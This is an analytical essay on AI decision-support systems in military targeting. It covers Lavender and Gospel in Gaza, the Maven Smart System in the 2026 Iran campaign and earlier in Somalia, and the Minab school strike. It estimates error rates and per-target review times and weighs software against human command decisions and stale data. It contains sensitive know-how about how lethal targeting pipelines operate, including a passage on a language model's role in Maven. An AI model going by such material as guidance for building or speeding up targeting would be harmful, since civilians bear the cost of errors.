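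Officers sometimes estimated the number of civilians very crudely. A soldier told the Post that during a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit's analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people were still in the district, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the program showed a green light and the building went to a commander for a decision. The count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat. The percentage also covered the whole district, so a house crowded with people who had stayed could still show green.

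The officers' accounts conflict on timing. One told Abraham that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the general approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in, and another officer said that the tracking programs did not cover everyone Lavender had marked, tens of thousands of people, until some weeks later. So the size of the list is a poor guide to how many people on it the army attacked.

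### The military's denial and the Post's investigation

The Israeli military rejects most of this. In a statement last updated on 19 October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps analysts connect what they already know. Under its rules, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike individually, and neither tool may be the only basis for a target. In an earlier reply to the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its material, the IDF also denied using artificial intelligence to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

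The military's denial about prediction is hard to accept, because in a 2023 lecture the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a program that rates people by how closely they resemble known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. In the rest of its case, the military mostly describes its regulations, whereas the officers described what they did under pressure, so both accounts could be accurate. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible and places the legal and ethical problem in what happens after the machine's initial screening.

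The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents. Its sources said vetting a nomination took from three minutes to five hours. Analysts had needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army cut this to one at the start of the war. One person said that at times the only check was whether the target was male. A soldier reported that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without checking Lavender's predictions.

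### The dispute over the 20 seconds

A senior officer, called B in the +972 report, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They think Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Their only source is the Post's investigation, which supports their claim less than they suggest. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, and five hours is long enough for a proper investigation. But the same article confirms that reviewers sometimes checked only whether the target was a man, which could take as little time as B. said.

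B. was also describing only one stage of the process. The estimate of civilian harm came afterwards, so it is misleading to say that 20 seconds passed between a name appearing on the list and the strike. The time probably varied between units and from week to week, and B.'s figure may be right for junior targets in his own operations room but not for the whole army.

The second half of the footnote fits B.'s story well. He said the check shrank because the program was right most of the time. His superiors had seen a 90 per cent success rate and decided it was good enough.

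### A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names

If one nomination in ten was wrong, roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. If the sample behind that error rate contained 400 names, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent, or between about 2,600 and 4,800 people.

There are reasons to think the real number was higher. The 90 per cent is an average, and names just above the cut-off score are less certain than names near the top. Lowering the cut-off, as B. said officers did on days without enough targets, therefore adds names that are wrong more often than average. The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's police and civil defence as well as an army. One officer who worked with the data scientists said they had included civil defence workers in the training data as "Hamas operatives". A correct name could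 also lead to the wrong person. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

A check on the target's sex would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife. But Lavender flagged people who resembled militants, so its mistakes were mostly policemen, male relatives, and men who shared a militant's name and nickname. If one in ten of its 3,700 wrong names was a woman's, the check removed 370 people and left 3,330. It would have removed about 1,850 if the wrong names had been drawn at random from the adult population, because about half would have been women. An officer could not tell a militant's voice from his brother's, however carefully he listened, unless he already knew one of the voices.

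Longer reviews would have been possible if commanders had been willing to bomb more slowly, though one officer defended the short checks by saying that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock in the early days. If each had worked eight hours a day on nothing but Lavender's list, they could have checked all 37,000 names in about two hours at 20 seconds each, most of a day at three minutes each, or about 11 weeks at five hours each. The true times would be longer, because the soldiers also had to vet Gospel's nominations.

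### Errors, limits and the demand for targets

In a November 2023 report on Gospel, Abraham attributed the destruction to several causes, including looser limits on civilian deaths and the software's supply of new targets. The figures in his later report allow a rough comparison between those limits and the software's mistakes.

One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians in it. If 100 such houses were bombed, Lavender was wrong about one man in ten, and everyone inside died, the strikes would kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, including the ten men wrongly nominated. Perfect software would spare those ten men and their households, 110 people in all, but 900 civilians would still die. A limit of five civilians per strike, which B. said applied for a time after the first week, would rule out all 100 strikes.

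On these numbers, the limit did far more harm than the errors. Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, people had set the wrong rules. The limit was also new. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Abraham quotes a general who said that in the American-led war against Islamic State, the usual figure for a low-level commander was zero civilian deaths, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

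The effect of demand for targets is harder to measure because it acted through the other two causes. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." On slow days officers accepted lower scores. Another officer noticed that the number of attacks had fallen and added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He said this made sense to him then but seemed a serious decision in retrospect. In these cases officers adjusted the standard of proof to keep up the pace.

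Without the software, the army might have had to slow its bombing. According to the Post, the target bank ran low early in the war, and Gospel refilled it so that the bombing could continue without a break. A shortage of approved targets would have given commanders an unplanned pause, as nightfall and fuel shortages did in 1940 and 1991, and perhaps a reason to ask what further bombing was for. An officer identified as C. said that when his unit called off one attack, it moved on to the next, with another 36,000 names on the list.

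Supporters of the software argue that speed and accuracy both save lives. The military told the Post that its tools had reduced harm to civilians. Blaise Misztal, of a pro-Israel security institute in Washington, argued that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy weapons, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. That may hold for rocket launchers, but this war lasted two years, until a ceasefire in October 2025. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the Israeli military used the tools more for speed than for accuracy. Mimran, who wants Western armies to adopt such software, doubted that it had improved the quality of decisions.

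B. had a better argument. Everyone in his unit had lost somebody on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. A program that applies one standard to everybody could limit how much grief distorts judgement, but in Gaza it could do little, because the same grieving army chose the cut-off score and the limit on civilian deaths.

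### Permissive judgement and eroded judgement

According to the officers, senior commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong and approved the list anyway. They also decided how many civilian deaths to accept in order to kill a junior militant. These were human judgements, and very permissive ones. All six officers said that the massacres of 7 October had shaped the policy, and two used the word "revenge". The software may have made the policy easier to defend. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that it made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

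In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, and its June 2026 report counted 20,000 children killed since October 2023, according to UN News (2026). Israel called the new report a "libellous sham". The International Court of Justice was still hearing a separate genocide case at the time (Legit.ng, *UN Commission Says Israel Committing Genocide by Targeting Children in Gaza*). If the commission is right, longer checks on Lavender's names would have saved fewer people than one might expect, because commanders who intended genocide could have found other targets.

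The lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak place more of the blame on the tool. In their analysis, which they discuss in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they conclude that Lavender violates the laws of war. A score built on phone habits can reverse the legal presumption of civilian status for thousands of people at once, depending on what the analyst must do next. Using a high score to start an investigation is compatible with the law, but requiring officers to treat it as an order is very hard to defend.

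Judgement did erode at lower ranks. A fixed limit meant that someone senior had decided once for a whole category of people, and nobody afterwards had to weigh a particular man against the family in his house. The military denies approving strikes by category. B. had the authority to refuse a target but almost nothing to base a refusal on. His superiors had taken the judgement out of his job, so automation bias is the wrong term for this. Kahn and colleagues exclude operators who are instructed to follow the algorithm uncritically, and B.'s instructions came close to that.

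The erosion appears to have begun before the war. Former officials told the Post that daily intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a finding came from a person or a program. Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists in favour of engineers, although an audit found one of its language programs less accurate than a human officer. Low-level analysts had once been free to take warnings directly to top commanders, but before 7 October an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's commanders in time. Two former senior commanders blame much of that failure on the unit's enthusiasm for artificial intelligence. They may be right about the meeting, but Israeli intelligence also dismissed good warnings before the 1973 war, when it had no such software.

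## The Maven system and the pace of the 2026 campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to military fact sheets that Defense One (2026) collected. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, put the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). That is about 340 a day, close to Israel's average in Gaza in the autumn of 2023. The Americans used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that covers more of the targeting work than Gospel or Lavender. An officer can use it to find a target, choose a weapon, send the order and view the damage on one screen.

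### From a camera to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project until 2021. Google supplied some of the early software but left after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, built the Maven Smart System that military commands use now. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, describes how the system works, based on Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

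In 2024 Central Command fed Maven data from 179 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Analysts had previously consulted these sources on separate terminals and sometimes worked from printouts. Computer-vision programs search the images for objects they are trained to recognise, such as missile launchers, and draw a yellow box around each one. People are supposed to check the labels. The detections appear on a shared map alongside the positions of friendly forces and information about the civilian population.

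When an officer selects a target, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The officer can compare how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it has. The request then goes up the chain of command for approval (Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition*, 2024). After the strike, drones and satellites film the result and the system stores the damage assessments. It can also turn those assessments into a new target list within minutes (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

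Language models joined the system in late 2024. Officers can question them in ordinary English, and the models look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. The first was Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon. Accounts differ on the models' role in choosing targets. Klare writes that commanders can have the combined system list radar stations or senior officers, for example, and rank them by strategic importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, says that Claude recommends no targets directly and mainly helps the other parts of the software work together. The difference matters because ranking a radar station above a missile battery takes judgement, not just the prediction, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, needed to find it.

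A person still decides whether to fire. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the system's developers counted six points in their decision cycle where a person took part. With Maven, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at another. She gathered this in 2023 and 2024, mostly before language models were added, so people may do less now.

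### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven is that roughly 20 people can now do targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used to develop the system. Probasco interviewed participants and watched one of the development sessions. She reports that the corps, with that many people, matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

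The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Vetting a practice target is probably quicker than vetting a building in a city, because no one lives near it. Probasco also left out operational details because the military still uses the system, so outsiders can't easily tell how closely the two cells' tasks matched.

According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS cites similar multiples from her book, in which an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency says computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. The figure of 5,000 therefore seems to come from what insiders told one reporter.

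Processing a target is also different from striking it, since officers can reject what the software proposes. The highest daily figure known from an earlier war is 267, much lower than 1,000. The 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven from 2022 to pass possible targets to Ukraine, passed that many on its busiest day and 70 on some others (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book).

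The opening day in Iran does not prove that Maven can find 1,000 targets in 24 hours. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack the result of months and sometimes years of planning against those particular targets. Headquarters and air-defence sites rarely move, so planners could have prepared most of the list before the war, though some of their information was out of date, as the strike on a school in Minab that day showed. Maven probably made more difference later. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that many of the later targets were probably moving or had not been on any list when the war began.

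### How many minutes per target

For illustration, assume the figures are all correct and each person works one 12-hour shift a day. A staff of 20 would then have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, a day between them. That gives 14.4 minutes of staff time to check each target at 1,000 targets a day, and 2.9 minutes at 5,000 a day. A cell of 2,000 people working the same shifts would have 24 hours of staff time for each of 1,000 targets.

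These minutes have to cover everything the cell does, including matching weapons to targets and writing orders. Central Command almost certainly had far more than 20 people on the work in Iran. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the system has over 100,000 users across the American military, though most of them probably had no part in approving strikes. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, even 20 people would have had 42 minutes for each target.

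But people never spent most of those 24 hours on analysis. Cukor said in March 2026 that before such software existed, his colleagues spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. For the same reason, Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI in selecting targets. He recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his headquarters often left information unused because it lacked analysts. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images.

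In the same rough calculation, Cukor's three per cent of 24 hours is 43 minutes of analysis. If the software did all the gathering, a cell of 20 could spend that long on each of at most about 333 targets a day. At 1,000 targets a day, each would get a third of that time, and at 5,000 a fifteenth.

Even if Cukor is right about the time saved, the checks can still get shorter. Commanders decide whether analysts use that time to examine each target more closely, move to other work or find more targets. In its published ambitions for Maven, the Army favours fewer people and more targets. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people doing that alone would have 72 seconds of staff time per decision.

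Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind a commander's decision now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. She gave the example of an army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. One officer's habits are weak evidence about a whole command, and he may have been accepting good recommendations. Manson told Hendrix that before anyone could judge the vetting, the military would have to disclose how long people take over each target and how many sources they use to confirm it. Maven could make the vetting easier to judge, because it tags every piece of data and an investigator could trace a decision back through that data.

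### The triage trap

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who works with special operations forces, warns of a "triage trap", in which software filters out the other plausible targets and leaves the officer only one to approve or refuse. This differs from automation bias, in which an officer sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. Teaching officers to be sceptical helps with automation bias, but neither scepticism nor more time would let them weigh a target they were never shown. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations and its own uncertainty, even if this slows decisions.

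Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy's side. His team used an AI system to watch a hotel's cameras for a man from the other team. The man left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system ranked the pictures from that exit's camera below better matches elsewhere, so nobody looked at them. Later, data from another sensor suggested that he had gone, and an analyst went back through the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert does not claim that the example proves a general rule.

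Human staffs have always filtered what reaches a commander. Before Maven, some drone footage went unwatched, so commanders never learned what it showed. Better software may well have reduced the number of targets missed this way. But a commander can ask a staff officer what was left out and why, which is harder with a software ranking that nobody in the room can explain. An enemy who discovers a weakness in widely used software can also exploit it wherever the software is used. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew the attackers' fire while the real weapons moved freely, and the attackers lost about half their force.

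Software can shape a decision by adding an option as well as by removing one. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's detection was correct, but it left the commander to judge during a raid whether the people in the vehicle were a threat, a decision he would not otherwise have faced.

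Talbert also proposes that one person find a target and another authorise the attack. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a view, and the person approving a strike would have to give a reason in one sentence. Talbert would relax such rules for missile defence, where decisions must be made within seconds, but keep them for planned strikes.

Maven's main convenience is that it combines many systems into one, but this also makes it harder to keep finding targets separate from approving them. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Moving a target between those systems by hand was slow and error-prone, but it may also have meant that more people saw the target.

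### Airwars' study of early Maven use in Somalia

The longest public record of what happened after Maven arrived comes from Somalia, where American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, for years. The Pentagon tried the first algorithms there in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that it chose Somalia partly because a failure there would attract less attention. Shabibi's study, which the monitoring group Airwars published in November 2026, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged American strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

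Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect a higher average per strike. Chance could easily produce a rise from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five (just over 30 of 153).

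The rules for strikes also changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, according to press reports, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty before a strike that no civilians would be hurt, according to The Intercept (2020). His administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes. The looser rules covered only the last nine months of the first period but all of the second, so they, rather than software, could explain much of the rise.

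Maven's contribution to the early strikes is also doubtful. The first algorithms examined each frame of video separately, so the boxes marking their detections flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Kraus recounts that operators kept the software disconnected until a Maven contractor helped them get some use out of it. During one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. The Pentagon does not usually disclose which strikes involved AI.

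The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the deaths. Shabibi's main conclusion is only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, although looser rules could also have hidden a benefit. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. One member of the Maven team pointed to the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, in which Maven played no part. He wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had adopted Maven's software on its drones sooner.

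He may be right about Kabul, but a more accurate system can still cause more deaths if it leads to more strikes. With 153 strikes instead of 64, each would have had to kill 58 per cent fewer civilians on average to keep the total at 25.

### Who set the pace in Iran

Central Command's running totals show how quickly American forces struck targets in Iran at different stages of the campaign. The second-day figure comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* and the tenth-day figure from Mobility Engineering Tech's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Most of the totals are minimums given as round numbers, so the daily rates are approximate.

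| Day of the war | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 | Defense One |
| 2 | 1,250+ | 250 | WDEF |
| 10 | 5,000+ | 470 | Mobility Engineering Tech |
| 13 | about 6,000 | 330 | CENTCOM |
| 29 | 11,000+ | 310 | CENTCOM |
| 38 | 13,000+ | 220 | CENTCOM |

Aircraft probably limited the pace of strikes more than the software did. If the software had set the pace, the rate should have stayed near its capacity, but after the first day it was less than half of 1,000 targets a day, and it never came close to 5,000. By 28 March aircraft had flown more than 11,000 combat flights, about one for each target struck, and they need fuel, crews and repairs however long the target list is.

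Air forces normally start preparing a day's flights 72 hours ahead. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) propose using similar software to shorten that planning cycle. They also propose using it to speed up the supply of ammunition, because artillery that finds its targets faster will run out of shells faster. These changes would make forces more responsive, but they would also remove delays that have sometimes given commanders a chance to reconsider.

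People made the decisions about pace that are on record. Central Command began the campaign at the president's direction. At a press conference on 10 March, officials announced that the day's strikes would be the most intense so far. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, wrote the next day that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. Political leaders and commanders seem to have controlled the pace in that sense. Maven made a shortage of targets or analysts less likely to slow them down, much as Gospel refilled Israel's target bank.

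Cooper's assurance covers individual shots but not the purpose of the campaign. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, said during the war that "targetry" could not replace strategy. Joshi considered the operations excellent but saw no mechanism connecting the targets with the aims of the war.

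The campaign's stated aim made that confusion easier. Central Command's fact sheets define the task as dismantling the Iranian regime's security apparatus and list the number of targets struck, but no particular number would mean the task was finished. In 1991, by contrast, Bush had a recognisable point at which to stop, when Kuwait was freed. The joint American and Israeli attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son took over. In late November, almost nine months later, Iran was still striking American forces and oil tankers, although former officials told O'Connor that the targeting software had largely worked as designed.

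## The strike on the school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country. It was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian working week. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The school adjoined a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the part of Iran's armed forces that answers directly to the supreme leader. Satellite images show at least six precise hits inside the base and another on the school, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Bloomberg later reported that two missiles had struck the school and its grounds.

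Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 182. Iranian state media reported the highest, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which reviewed lists with dozens of names. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR published by Michigan Public, gives a count of at least 165 civilians. In September, Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

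On 7 March President Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran". ProPublica recounts that the next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer, reports that a preliminary military inquiry then found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service.

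### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the naval base, but by 2017 the Iranians had walled it off and given it separate entrances. A 2018 satellite picture shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's investigation. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

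American records did not keep up. The DIA's main database of possible targets, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing faults in 2020. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. These details come from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

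In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who planned strikes. Other staff reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none updated its entry.

A newsletter writer who uses the name dolos offers a plausible guess about those reviews. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos supposes that planners had listed the whole compound as one target, with aim points on individual buildings, in a contingency plan for war with Iran, and that analysts went over the plan at every crisis. In a later post, *Oops we did it again*, dolos imagines an analyst looking at a large rectangle drawn around a base, seeing that the base was still there, and marking it "no change".

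The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the playground markings had been visible for at least a year, and a more recent photograph would have added little. The reviewers seem to have had this evidence, or could easily have obtained it, but were apparently checking for something else.

### The checks in the last days before the war

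American doctrine makes target vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but it is still unclear whether that review included formal vetting.

Former officers told the news site Semafor that people usually review each planned target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they said, reviewers can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, pixel by pixel. A reviewer who sees nothing odd has no reason to ask for this comparison, and it is unclear whether anyone did at Minab.

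In July CNN's sources said that senior commanders had received database warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has published nothing to check their account against. If they are right, this was worse than an oversight, because the commanders had the authority to wait and chose not to despite the warnings.

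The Pentagon's civilian-protection staff might have asked about a school, but the department had cut their number by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, on orders from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the civilian-protection measures required of it, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026).

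Planners had prepared most of the first day's 1,000 targets long before, so the old team would not have had to get through them all in one day. In a single 12-hour day, even that team of ten could have spent only about seven minutes on each target, and one person could have spent only 43 seconds.

After launch, there was little chance of a correction, because a Tomahawk has no crew. A pilot over a target can sometimes see that it does not match the target file, for example by noticing a playground, and turn back.

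### The dispute over blaming AI

Critics blamed artificial intelligence within days, partly because of the public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. On 18 March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign instead blamed the analysts who build target lists ahead of a possible war. They said that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but the naval base had probably been on a list for years, so Claude did not need to suggest it.

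Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. This is a fair point about what software could do, but it is weaker evidence about what happened, because several of his sources were describing how the military normally selects targets and the formal investigation had only just begun.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also holds the Pentagon responsible. Crootof (2026) places Minab alongside an American strike on a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and the Kabul drone strike of 2021. In both cases the United States called the result a tragic mistake or a tragic incident.

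Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, gave AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and the staff cuts. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command expected the system to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself, but it did not do so for Minab. One official said they had learned from Minab never to be too sure of their intelligence, as reported in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026). Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

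The officials in Erfan's article described several failures, most of which involved people and old databases. The headline goes further than the article by saying that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike.

Bloomberg's and Semafor's accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Analysts let a false entry stand for years, and then some of the staff who might have caught it thought a program was doing the checking. This is a slightly unusual kind of automation bias, because it could occur without Maven recommending anything. The staff relied on the absence of a warning, which seems like evidence that the data are current if an officer believes the system checks for old data.

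Bloomberg's report is harder to reconcile with CNN's. Staff are unlikely to have been waiting for a warning that never came while their commanders were dismissing warnings. The platform may have warned in general terms that many entries were old, while staff expected Maven to identify the specific entries that were no longer correct. Only the investigators could confirm this, and they have not published their findings.

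David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, believes that a human made the final decision. Hegseth made the same point about the whole war when he told senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions" (NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026)). Both are probably right, but whoever approved the strike had a file that described a school as a naval building. A person in that position can refuse only if something in the file, or missing from it, gives them a reason. If CNN's sources are right, the age of the intelligence was such a reason, and senior commanders knew about it.

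### The decline of targeting as a profession

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades in which the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

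Counterterrorism probably taught different habits from those needed in a war against a state. A drone crew hunting one man may watch his house for days and see who comes and goes. A war against a state needs people who will keep thousands of entries about buildings up to date for years, although most of those entries will never matter. An analyst who marks a compound "no change" will hardly ever learn whether that was correct, so by Kahneman and Klein's test even long experience may not produce good intuition.

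Shanahan has some interest in defending the software he helped to introduce, but he also told Albergotti that people might come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. His dates matter for any claim that Maven destroyed the military's judgement. Headquarters were already short of targeting specialists, the people most likely to question a bad entry, in the year the project began, long before commands could run a campaign on it. Maven may since have made rebuilding the profession seem less urgent, though nobody has shown that it did.

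### What would have caught the error

A slower campaign would not have been enough by itself. The false entry had survived since at least 2017, mostly in peacetime, without time pressure. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 also counts against a simple link between speed and error. The CIA meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA had plenty of time, and its director, George Tenet, told Congress that this was the only target it had nominated in the whole war.

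More time just before the war might have helped more, if commanders had used it to act on the warnings. Warnings about old data are easy to dismiss when much of the target list relies on old data. In a hypothetical case, 500 of the first 1,000 targets carry such a warning, and five of those 500 sites have become civilian. A commander who ignored every warning would be right 99 times in 100, but if each of the five mistakes killed 100 people, he would kill 500. At an hour per target, 42 analysts could have checked all 500 sites in one 12-hour day.

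Washington chose when to begin, so it could probably have waited that day. But a delay can lose an attacker the advantage of surprise, and the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Minab is also close to the Strait of Hormuz, where Iranian naval forces could threaten American ships. Still, commanders could have attacked on the same morning and held back only the fixed targets with old files until somebody had looked at them.

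Much of the harm also came from the timing of the strike. The missile hit on a school morning. If planners had scheduled the attack on the naval base at Minab for that night, the same false database entry would have led them to strike an empty building, even if nobody had known about the school. Planners cannot count on a mistaken target being empty at night.

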